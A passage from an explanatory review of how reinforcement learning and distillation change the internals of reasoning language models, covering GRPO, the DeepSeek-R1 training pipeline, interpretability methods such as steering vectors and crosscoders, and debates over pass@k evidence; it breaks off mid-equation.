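# What changes inside language models trained to reason by reinforcement learning or by distillation

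## How base models become reasoners, and how researchers look inside them

A large language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Researchers call the result a base model. Given a mathematics problem, a base model usually writes a fairly short solution and stops. A reasoning model has had further training to write a long chain of thought, called a trace, before its answer. Traces can run to thousands of tokens. They include verification, which means checking an intermediate or final result, and backtracking, which means dropping one line of reasoning for another, often after the word "Wait".

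Developers produce reasoning models in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and a program rewards the attempts that end in the right answer. In distillation, the model learns to imitate traces that another reasoning model wrote. Both methods change the model's weights but not its architecture. Researchers are still working out what the trained model computes that the original did not.

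### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning needs a source of rewards. Developers of chat models had mostly used a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a variant in which a fixed checking function replaces that second network. For a mathematics problem the function compares the final answer with a reference answer; for a programming problem it can run tests. Training then maximises the average of

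v(x, y) − β · KL(model ‖ reference)

where v is the checker's verdict on answer y to problem x. The KL term measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy, and β sets how heavily that movement counts against the model.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning models with one such algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains an extra network to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO drops this network and scores each attempt against other attempts at the same problem.

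Suppose the model makes eight attempts at one problem and three of them end in the right answer. The rewards are three ones and five zeros, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of √(3 × 5)/8, or about 0.484. The score of each attempt, its advantage, is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

- each correct attempt: (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ +1.29
- each wrong attempt: (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ −0.77

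GRPO assigns this same number to every token in the attempt. It then adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens of the three correct attempts more likely in their contexts and those of the five wrong attempts less likely. The KL penalty and a clipping rule keep the adjustment small. The clipping rule ignores any further gain from changing a token's probability once that probability has moved too far in one update.

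This way of assigning credit is crude because the update reinforces or discourages an attempt as a whole, including any useless detour in a correct attempt and any sound check in a wrong one. It takes many problems for the updates to favor, on average, the tokens that help.

For right-or-wrong rewards the size of the update has a simple form, which Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derived exactly. With k correct attempts out of G, and leaving the two brakes aside, the update for that problem is

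√(k(G − k))/G × (average direction of correct attempts − average direction of wrong attempts)

where the "direction" of an attempt is the change in the weights that would most quickly raise its probability. The multiplier is 0.484 for three correct out of eight, 0.5 for four, 0.33 for one, and zero for none or all eight. So a problem the model always fails teaches it nothing. A problem it solves 5% of the time will produce no correct attempt in about two-thirds of groups of eight. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous and hence useless.

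Reinforcement learning can only reward text that the model itself has produced, which gives an initial reason to suspect that it mostly strengthens what the base model can already do. The argument isn't conclusive, because training runs for thousands of steps and each step shifts the distribution of the model's attempts. An approach that was extremely rare at the start can therefore become common enough to reinforce later.

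### Distillation

Distillation, in the sense that matters here, is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on traces: a student model practises predicting the next token of texts that a teacher model wrote. For a problem x and a teacher trace of tokens y₁, y₂, …, y_T, the student's loss is

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the student gives to the token the teacher in fact wrote. Say the teacher wrote "Wait" at some point and the student gives that word a probability of 0.05. The contribution of that position is −log 0.05, about 3.0. After training has raised the probability to 0.5, the contribution is about 0.7.

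In distillation, the student gets a target at every token, whereas reinforcement learning supplies one number for a whole attempt. The student can also learn from traces it would have had no chance of writing itself. If the teacher's habits are unfamiliar, the loss starts high and training adjusts the weights until it falls. But the student never learns from its own mistakes, because its own attempts are not used in training. The loss also treats tokens that carry the tone the same as tokens that carry the mathematics, so "Hmm, okay" counts as much as a line of algebra with the same number of tokens.

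### The DeepSeek family and its neighbours

Much of the research on reasoning models relies on one group of models, whose weights Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) released with *DeepSeek-R1*. A peer-reviewed account appeared in *Nature* as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). R1-Zero and R1 both derive from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of which are used to process each token.

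DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to V3-Base, with no fine-tuning beforehand. Each step used 32 questions and 16 attempts at each, and training lasted 10,400 steps. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for placing the reasoning between designated tags. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek also counted reflective words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", none of which the reward mentioned, and found five to seven times as many as at the start. "Wait" itself hardly occurred in early training and became frequent only after about step 8,000. (DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt at step 8,200, so the timing is hard to interpret.)

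R1-Zero's traces were difficult to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1 the company therefore went through four stages:

1. It fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of R1-Zero traces, rewritten in a conversational first-person style. The result was a checkpoint with the name Dev1.
2. It trained Dev1 by reinforcement learning, which gave Dev2.
3. It sampled new traces from Dev2, kept about 600,000 with correct answers, added about 200,000 samples of writing, factual questions and other non-reasoning material, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set. This gave Dev3.
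4. It trained Dev3 by reinforcement learning for 1,700 more steps, with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness as well as for correct answers. This gave R1.

Stage 3 started from V3-Base, not Dev2, so the weight changes that reinforcement learning made in stage 2 affected the final model only through the text that the stage 2 model had generated. Guo and colleagues report AIME accuracy of 78.1% for Dev3 and 79.8% for R1, so nearly all of R1's score on that test was in place after supervised fine-tuning on traces. Because R1 had both kinds of training, R1-Zero is the cleaner example of what reinforcement learning does.

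The R1-Distill models are six smaller models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the same 800,000 samples, with no reinforcement learning of their own. Their direct teacher was Dev2, though DeepSeek describes the samples as R1's. The six models had different starting points, which affects any before-and-after comparison. The 1.5B and 7B Qwen models (B stands for billions of parameters) started from Qwen2.5-Math, a family specialised in mathematics, and the 14B and 32B models started from the general Qwen2.5. The 8B Llama model started from a plain base model, Llama-3.1-8B, but the 70B one started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which had already been trained as a chat assistant.

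DeepSeek also trained one version of Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning and another by distillation, and the distilled version scored higher. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the learning rate, which scales each change to the weights, was 2 × 10⁻⁶ for reinforcement learning and began at 6 × 10⁻⁵ for distillation. Comparisons of how much the two methods move the weights need to account for this thirtyfold difference, which is separate from any difference in the training signal.

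R1-Zero is too large for most laboratories to study in detail, so they usually study Open-Reasoner-Zero instead, a set of models from 0.5B to 32B trained by reinforcement learning directly from Qwen2.5 base models (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, 2025). The recipe differs from DeepSeek's in that it uses PPO instead of GRPO, has no KL penalty, and gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, with no reward for format. Accuracy and trace length still grew together, much as in R1-Zero. Hu and colleagues also found that their prompt, which asks for reasoning and then an answer between tags, was enough to make the base model produce the right format with high probability before any reinforcement learning.

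QwQ-32B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, had both kinds of training. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) lists it as trained by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning demonstrations, then by reinforcement learning. Its model card cites an announcement whose subtitle, "Embracing the Power of Reinforcement Learning", mentions only the second stage.

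Small models, too, are commonly trained with both distillation and reinforcement learning. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists several, including DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which is R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B trained further with GRPO. Comparing these two models isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, but on a model that already reasons at length. A comparison between DeepScaleR and the original Qwen model mixes the effects of distillation and reinforcement learning.

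| Model | Starting point | Reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Reinforcement learning only |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5 base models | Reinforcement learning only |
| R1-Distill models | Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math and Llama models | Distillation only |
| R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Both, in alternation |
| QwQ-32B | A 32B Qwen model | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning |
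| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |

Base models may also have learned from other models' output. DeepSeek acknowledges that V3-Base's training text included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, as well as a good deal of worked mathematics and code. A backtracking direction found in a recent base model may therefore come from ordinary human text or from the output of other models. To limit this problem, DeepSeek repeated its reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. The trained version scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, against 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version of the same model. Large-scale reinforcement learning can evidently raise accuracy without reasoning-model traces in the pretraining data, though the scores reveal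 little about what changes inside the model.

### Looking inside

A reasoning trace is behaviour, and a mechanism is the internal computation that produces it. Two models can write the same "Wait, let me check" through different mechanisms. The examples that follow use invented numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

Most of the tools work on the residual stream, a vector (a list of numbers) that the network keeps at each token position. In Qwen2.5-1.5B the vector has 1,536 entries. Each layer reads the vector and adds the result of its computation back in. The two main components are attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and feed-forward blocks, which transform what is already at the position. After the last layer, the network converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. Suppose a reasoning trace has just reached "7 × 8 = 54". Early layers might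 add the information that 54 is a number, middle layers that it is given as the result of a product, and later layers, if the network detects the error, something that makes "Wait" a likely next token. Because layers work by addition, it makes sense to look for features, which are directions in the vector space that each represent one property.

The simplest way to find a candidate direction is to take a difference of means. A researcher records the vectors at one layer just before the model backtracks, records others from ordinary positions, averages each set, and subtracts the second average from the first. If the averages are (2.0, 1.0) and (0.5, 1.0), the difference is (1.5, 0). This difference becomes a steering vector when the researcher adds it to the residual stream as the model writes. If the model then backtracks more often, the direction is sufficient to promote backtracking in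 that model and at that strength, but the model may not normally rely on it. The difference also includes anything else that differed between the two sets, such as position in the trace. If the researcher only counts words, a vector that raises doubt will be hard to tell from one that only makes the word "Wait" more likely. The effect also depends on how strongly the vector is applied. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey of this field by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), describes work in which too much steering sent the model back to its original behaviour.

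A probe works in the other direction, from activations to a label. It is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a property from the residual stream. For example, one could record one layer's vectors at the end of a thousand intermediate results, mark each result right or wrong, and train the probe on most of them. If it then classifies 80% of the remainder correctly, where guessing would get 50%, the information is present at that layer. The same survey reports that linear probes on specific layers have predicted whether a model's answers are correct. This evidence is correlational, since the network may carry information that none of its later layers use, and a probe with many parameters can work out a property that the network itself never computed.

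Both methods need the researcher to name the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a separate small network that learns a dictionary of directions and rewrites each vector as a sum of a few of them:

vector ≈ constant + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, with almost every a equal to zero

At "Wait, 7 × 8 is 56", two entries might be active, one at 2.1 that also responds to multiplication elsewhere and one at 1.4 that responds to corrections. A person or another language model labels each entry after reading the passages that activate it most strongly. Researchers have built such dictionaries for both R1 and its students. The labels are interpretations, and the dictionaries are trained only for accurate reconstruction. Venhoff and colleagues note that the resulting directions explain variance but may not be the ones that cause anything. The dictionaries may also be unstable. When Venhoff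 and colleagues retrained a very small SAE, with 15 entries, from five random starting points, 93% of entries matched between runs, but they cite a matching rate of only about 30% for large SAEs. An SAE feature is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to test by steering or removal.

A crosscoder extends the same idea to two models. It takes the vectors that a base model and its reasoning descendant produce on the same text, and learns one dictionary in which every entry has a separate direction for each model. If the directions for "correction" have length 0.8 in both models, the crosscoder has found a shared feature. If the lengths are 0.02 in the base model and 0.9 in the reasoning model, the feature looks exclusive to the reasoning model. This is about the most direct test available for new features, but it shares the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders. It can also mistake a shared feature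 for a new one if it fits the base model imperfectly, and whether a feature counts as exclusive depends on the chosen cut-off. The result again describes which features are present, without yet giving evidence of what they do.

In ablation, researchers remove a component or feature to test whether the model needs it for a particular behavior. For a feature with unit direction d, one common method replaces the vector h with h − (h · d)d, which removes the part of h that lies along d and leaves the rest unchanged. If the model backtracked in 40% of traces before the ablation and 5% after, this suggests that it needed that direction for most of its backtracking. The removal could also have damaged the model generally, so careful researchers also ablate random directions and check that unrelated abilities survive. If backtracking doesn't drop, the model may still normally use that direction,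 because another component may take over the lost function.

The most ambitious kind of claim identifies a circuit, which is a set of components and the connections through which they jointly produce a behaviour. A verification circuit might consist of one attention head that fetches the target value from the problem, another that fetches the value just computed, and a feed-forward block that raises the probability of "Wait" when the two values differ. To test such a claim, a researcher disables everything outside the circuit to see whether the behaviour survives (sufficiency), then disables the parts inside it to see whether the behaviour disappears (necessity). Researchers usually establish circuits on short, uniform prompts, so they need further work to show that the same components operate in a free-running trace of ten thousand tokens.

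To compare a base model with its reasoning version, researchers often measure how much of the accuracy gap between them an intervention closes. If the base model solves 40% of problems, the reasoning model 80%, and the base model with a steering vector 70%, the vector recovers 30 of the 40 percentage points, or 75% of the gap. A high figure means the intervention is enough to reproduce most of the gain. A low figure may mean that training did something more complicated, or only that the researcher chose a poor vector.

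### Three views, and a caution about distilled models

Researchers have used these tools to argue for three views of what reasoning training changes. The first is that the base model already has the mechanisms for checking and backtracking, and training teaches it when to use them. The second is that training builds new features or circuits that the base model lacks. The third is that much of the visible change is in wording and format, so the model's writing can change far more than the computation behind it. All three can be partly true, and the balance may well depend on the behaviour, the size of the model and the kind of training.

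The R1-Distill models were trained without reinforcement learning, but studies of "reasoning models" often use them because they are small and free to download, and readers can easily mistake the results for facts about reinforcement learning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that two of the most popular, the 8B Llama and 7B Qwen students, had no reinforcement learning. It adds that Qwen3-8B, which many people take for a product of reinforcement learning, also got its reasoning from a larger teacher and skipped the reinforcement learning stages. A backtracking feature in R1-Distill-Llama-8B may well descend from a habit that reinforcement learning first produced in DeepSeek's much larger model. But the student learned the habit by imitating text, and the changes this made inside Llama-3.1-8B may differ from those that rewards made inside V3-Base. To support a claim about reinforcement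 learning, a study has to look at a model such as Open-Reasoner-Zero, or compare checkpoints from immediately before and after a reinforcement learning stage.

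## The case that training redirects what the base model already has

Pretraining text contains many worked solutions with corrections, forum threads in which someone spots a mistake, and proofs in which someone tries an approach and drops it. A model that predicts such text well probably has to track whether an argument is going wrong. On the redirection view, reasoning training adds few new signals for tracking this. It connects the existing signals to behaviour that the base model seldom shows, so that a signal that a step looks doubtful now leads the model to write "Wait".

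If training redirects what the base model already has, a direction taken from the base model should be able to control reasoning in the trained model. A small change to the weights should produce most of the improvement, and the base model should solve most of the same problems if it gets enough attempts. Researchers have found some support for each prediction, but they mostly used distilled models when looking inside the network and models trained by reinforcement learning when testing repeated attempts.

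### A backtracking direction that the base model does not use

The most direct internal evidence comes from Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the student that DeepSeek made from it by distillation alone. They gave the student 300 prompts in ten categories and had OpenAI's GPT-4o mark the sentences in its traces that backtracked. Then they ran both models over the same traces, recorded the residual stream, and computed a difference of means:

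v = MeanAct(D₊) − MeanAct(D)

MeanAct(D) = (1/|D|) Σᵢ (1/|Sᵢ|) Σₛ A(pᵢ)[s], with s running over Sᵢ

D is the full set of examples, and D₊ is the subset with backtracking. For example i, pᵢ is the text, Sᵢ is the set of chosen positions, and A(pᵢ)[s] is the vector at position s. MeanAct averages over positions within each example, then over examples. Because D includes D₊, v has the same direction as the difference between the mean for backtracking examples and the mean for all others, but is slightly shorter, by 2% if 2% of the examples backtrack.

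Ward and colleagues took the activations from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking sentence, a window that usually covers the start of the previous sentence. The model is still several tokens away from writing "Wait" at that point, so a direction from there is more likely to reflect something that leads to backtracking than to reflect the word itself. Vectors from this window also steered better than vectors from the backtracking position.

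They computed one vector from the student's activations and another from the base model's. Both worked best at around layer 10 of 32, where their cosine similarity was about 0.74, an angle of roughly 42 degrees. Two random directions in Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096-dimensional activation space would almost always have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero. Some resemblance was inevitable, though, because the student began as a copy of the base model and both models processed the same text.

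The steering result is harder to dismiss. When Ward and colleagues added the base-derived vector to the student's residual stream, the student wrote "Wait" and "Hmm" far more often, and the vector worked about as well as the one derived from the student itself. The base model never backtracked, whichever vector they added. So the base model has a direction that can trigger backtracking in its student, but it lacks the later computation that turns this direction into backtracking, which distillation apparently supplied. The base model, Llama-3.1, is unlikely to have learned the direction from other reasoning models' output, because it came out in July 2024, before the first of them.

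Any large push might unsettle a model enough to make it hesitate, so Ward and colleagues tried five other interventions:

- adding the average activation;
- adding random noise;
- scaling up the existing activation;
- adding a difference-of-means vector for deductions;
- adding a difference-of-means vector for restatements of the problem.

The backtracking vector had a much larger effect than any of these, but noise also made "Wait" more frequent while the text stayed coherent. Ward and colleagues call the effect of noise small in an online summary, but nobody predicted it. It may mean that backtracking in the distilled model is easy to trigger, in which case a successful steering vector is somewhat less informative than it looks.

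The base-derived vector from layer 10 must work through the computation in the layers above it, rather than by directly raising the score of the token "Wait". The network's last step multiplies the residual stream by a matrix that holds one direction per token. The logit lens applies this matrix to an intermediate vector to show which tokens the vector directly favours. The layer-10 vector had no significant positive score for tokens containing "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did favour those tokens, yet they steered less well.

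However, the direction is present nearly everywhere in a trace, often without any backtracking afterward, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Steering works at moderate strengths but not at small ones. Ward and colleagues suspect that the direction is one of several signals acting together, and they present the result as an existence proof from a single pair of models.

Their measure was also rough, because it counted words. GPT-4o classified 63% of the sentences containing "wait" as backtracking without steering, but only 48% at the strongest steering. When the researchers judged such sentences themselves, they classified about 83% as backtracking. So some of the extra "Waits" probably didn't mark backtracking, though most seem to have.

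Nobody knows what the direction represents. Ward and colleagues looked into "uncertainty" without a conclusive result, but later work makes that reading more plausible. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, interrupted three 32B models whenever they proposed an answer and prompted for a confidence rating from 0 to 9. The difference of means between high and low ratings gave a confidence direction. They then added it or subtracted it just after a proposed answer, and compared the chance that the next word would be one like "Wait" in the two cases:

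| Model | Training | Change with confidence direction | Change with direction fitted to backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B Think | Both | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-32B | Both | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation only | 0.74 | 0.81 |

The reverse did not work, as the backtracking direction moved the confidence ratings by only about a point, compared with four to six points for the confidence direction. This is what one would expect if low confidence leads to backtracking. These are all reasoning models, though, so the experiment doesn't establish that Llama's base model has the same direction.

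Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, reached a similar conclusion about another distilled model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They kept the feed-forward blocks of its starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and trained a sparse add-on to supply what the distilled model's blocks do differently. About 2.5% of the add-on's features accounted for hesitation words such as "wait". Otherwise, producing these words depended largely on computation that the starting model already performed.

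### How small a change is enough

If most of the machinery is in place, a small change to the weights should be enough to bring it out. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, tested this with close to the smallest change that can still reach every layer. One attention matrix in Qwen2.5-32B has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, about 26 million numbers, and ordinary fine-tuning can alter all of them separately. A rank-1 update adds only the product of one column b and one row aᵀ:

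W′ = W + b aᵀ, so W′x = Wx + (a · x) b

The term a · x is a number that measures how far the input x points along a. The update multiplies b by this number and adds the result to the output. If a = (1, 0), b = (0, 2) and x = (3, 5), then a · x is 3 and the update adds (0, 6). The update to each matrix therefore depends on only one direction in the input and changes the output along only one direction. Specifying the update takes 10,240 numbers instead of 26 million.

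Ward, Riechers and Shai added an update of this kind to seven matrices in each of the 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and left the original weights alone. Together, the 448 updates, called an adapter, had less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model. They trained the adapter on 1,000 traces that R1 had written, about 10 million tokens. For comparison, they also fine-tuned all the model's weights on the same traces, so both versions are products of distillation. The benchmarks were competition mathematics problems (AIME and MATH500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond).

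| Benchmark | Original model | Rank-1 adapter | Full fine-tune | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, without figures | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The AIME has only 30 problems, so the adapter's shortfall there is just three. The base model must already have known most of the mathematics and science, because so few parameters and examples are unlikely to have taught it this much from nothing.

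That conclusion is weaker than it may sound. The starting point was an instruction-tuned model that already wrote step-by-step solutions, not a raw base model. The comparison model was fine-tuned on 1,000 traces, whereas DeepSeek used 800,000 samples for its R1-Distill models, and Ward, Riechers and Shai accept that larger datasets probably teach circuits that theirs did not. The researchers also imposed the rank-1 limit themselves, so the experiment tests whether rank-1 changes are enough, not what unrestricted training does. And 448 small changes applied in sequence through 64 layers can add up to a complicated computation.

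Because a · x is one number per matrix and token, it shows when each component of the adapter is active. Ward, Riechers and Shai had a language model describe the passages that most strongly activated each component and each of a sample of ordinary neurons from the original model. The components responded more often than the neurons did to answers, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and the vocabulary of reasoning. One was active on "Wait", another on single-letter variables, and a third on the numbers that mark positions in a molecule. Only 22% of components had a single clear meaning, compared with 62% of the roughly 2,000 features from a sparse autoencoder trained on all 448 values of a · x together. These features mostly concerned mathematical operators, numbers, formatting, and words that steer an argument.

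Removing parts of the adapter gave some idea of which ones matter. Without the attention components, the model kept half of its gain on AIME and most of it on MATH500. Without the feed-forward components, it scored 13.3% on AIME, below the original model's score.

Steering along individual directions was inconclusive. It had a noticeable effect only at more than 50 times the normal activation, where the model tended to write "Wait", among other tokens. Random noise also made the Llama student write "Wait", so this effect may be weak evidence about the directions themselves.

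### What the base model can do with many attempts

Because reinforcement learning works from the model's own attempts, it is natural to ask what a trained model can do that its base model couldn't do with enough tries. The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

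If p is 5%, the chance of 64 failures in a row is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%, so pass@64 is about 96%. In practice p is unknown. Researchers draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random choice of k among the n would include a correct one:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. They then average over the problems in a benchmark.

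That average can be higher for one model at small k and for another at large k. Suppose a benchmark has two problems. The base model solves each in 5% of attempts, while the trained model solves one in 90% of attempts and never solves the other. The trained model then leads by 45% to 5% with one attempt per problem, but the base model leads by 96% to 50% with 64.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found such crossovers in mathematics, programming and visual problems. The mathematical models they tested were trained from Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 base models using only reinforcement learning. On Minerva, a benchmark of university-level science problems, a 32B base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version with 128 attempts per problem. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on olympiad-style problems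 for 450 steps of GRPO. Its accuracy on held-out problems rose from 10.2% to 28.3% with one attempt, but fell from 69.1% to 63.9% with 256. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains the pattern much as the two-problem example does: training raises the chance of solving some problems towards certainty and lowers it for others.

A model given many attempts can reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the traces behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. In GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model had at least one valid trace for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23. On the 2024 AIME, where they checked only six problems, the base model had one for 5 and the trained model for 4. The crossover also appeared on programming problems, which are hard to pass by guessing. A 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME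 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

Yue and colleagues also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's traces, and found it was about as high as for the base model's own more typical traces. This test used only two problems. They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, and that the base model's abilities limit what the trained model can solve.

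They reached a different conclusion about distillation. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B stayed clearly above Qwen2.5-Math-7B at both small and large k, which they took as a sign that it had learned new reasoning patterns from its teacher. This complicates the redirection view, because the internal evidence for that view comes from the same family of distilled models. A student can evidently reuse its base model's backtracking direction and still solve problems that the base model fails to solve in hundreds of attempts.

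In the best-known reply, *ProRL* (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA argued that crossovers appear in fields where base models have already had a lot of training, and that longer reinforcement learning can extend reasoning elsewhere. They applied reinforcement learning to R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model already trained by distillation. They used GRPO with several changes to keep the model's attempts varied. One was to replace the reference copy in the KL penalty from time to time, so that the penalty did not hold the model close to its original state.

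*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with ProRL, compared the models question by question, often with thousands of attempts at each. In three puzzle families, including one on colouring graphs with 20 vertices, ProRL stayed ahead of its starting model up to the largest number of attempts. On another set of hard graph-colouring problems, ProRL scored 96% with one attempt and its starting model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048. Across all the benchmarks, the second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, and failed on 175 that its starting model did solve. Only 9 of the 48 were mathematical. The gains outside mathematics fit ProRL's argument, but overall it lost more than three times as many questions as it gained.

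The evidence for the crossovers is weaker than the first plots suggested. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) retested four of the models that Yue and colleagues had used. All four curves crossed, but only one crossing was statistically significant, and only narrowly. It was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. The results also depend on the limit on trace length. DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview fell behind its distilled starting model when attempts could run to 32,000 tokens, but not when the limit was 8,000. The shorter limit cut off 31% of the starting model's attempts and 12% of DeepScaleR's, and truncated attempts count as wrong.

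With the longer limit and 1,060 fresh competition problems, Yang did find well-supported crossovers for DeepScaleR and ProRL, both at 1.5B, but none for two 7B models. All four models had been distilled and then trained with reinforcement learning. The losses came from 2–3% of the problems that the starting model could solve, where the trained model converged on a single wrong answer. For example, ProRL's starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts, while ProRL solved one in 105 of 128 and the other in none. Hard problems became easier on average, so reinforcement learning had not weakened the model in general.

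*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems the base model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during reinforcement learning, and treats this as new reasoning capacity. But the base model could probably already solve some of these problems occasionally, since a model that solves a problem in 0.3% of attempts has a 46% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

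### Why pass@k cannot settle what happens inside

A claim that the trained model's solutions "already exist" in the base model needs to specify a number of attempts. As Wu and colleagues point out, the function that turns a language model's scores into probabilities never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Every finite text therefore has some chance of appearing, including a proof that no one has yet found. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that ordinary reinforcement learning can only exploit, preserve or lose what the base model's distribution contains, which is hardly a limit if the distribution contains everything to some degree. Researchers can measure whether a solution turns up in 64, 256 or 8,192 attempts, and the answer depends on the number they choose.

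Small improvements can also look like a new ability. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each right 70% of the time, independently. It then completes the solution in 0.7²⁰, or 0.08%, of attempts, and has only about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model completes 36% of single attempts. On a benchmark, a problem the model almost never solved would become one it often solves, although training taught it no new step.

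It is just as easy to conclude wrongly from similar pass@k scores that training built nothing new. If training built an entirely new verification circuit that raised success on a problem from 5% to 90% per attempt, pass@k at k = 64 would rise only from 96% to practically 100%. The base model might have found its few correct answers by a lucky choice of method, and the trained model by catching its own mistakes. Pass@k doesn't capture this difference because it depends only on whether answers are correct.

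Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, measured both accuracy and internal activations at 13 checkpoints as OLMo-2-1B, a small open model with earlier supervised fine-tuning, was trained by reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3% with one attempt and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256 attempts, though the second rise is only three problems out of 128. They also planted arithmetic errors in correct solutions and trained probes to detect them from the model's activations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored between about 0.80 and 0.84 for the main type of error, with no trend across checkpoints. Another probe, for telling early checkpoints from late ones, scored 0.93 at the final answer and close to 0.5 at the reasoning steps, so the method could detect a change where there was one.

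A rise in pass@k at k = 256 is usually read as a sign of new ability, but the model's representation of errors had not changed. The training effect was small, however, and the model might have learned to make better use of an unchanged error signal, as the redirection view would predict.

Other internal evidence from reinforcement learning is more mixed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracked features across checkpoints and found a stable core that the base model already had and training amplified. It also found 13 features whose link to reasoning was indistinguishable from zero at the first few checkpoints and clearly positive by the end.

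## The case that training builds new features and circuits

If a feature has no link to reasoning early in training and a clear one at the end, it seems more likely that training built the feature than that it redirected an existing one. The redirection view also does not explain the later computation that a distilled student uses to turn its base model's backtracking direction into actual backtracking. That computation can reasonably be called a new circuit, even if its input already existed in the base model.

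Neither reinforcement learning nor distillation adds layers, attention heads or dimensions to the model. A "new" feature is therefore a direction that didn't carry that information before training. A "new" head in a circuit is an existing head whose output used to make little difference. Whether a feature or head counts as new depends heavily on whether the researchers' tools can detect a weak version of it in the base model.

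### Features that seem exclusive to distilled models

Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, looked for new features with crosscoders. They compared Qwen models of 1.5B, 7B and 14B with the R1-Distill versions, which had distillation only. Each crosscoder learned 32,768 features from the residual stream halfway up the network. Half of its 400 million training tokens came from traces that R1 had written and half from general text. Training minimised

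L = ‖a_A − â_A‖² + ‖a_B − â_B‖² + Σₖ fₖ (‖dₖᴬ‖ + ‖dₖᴮ‖)

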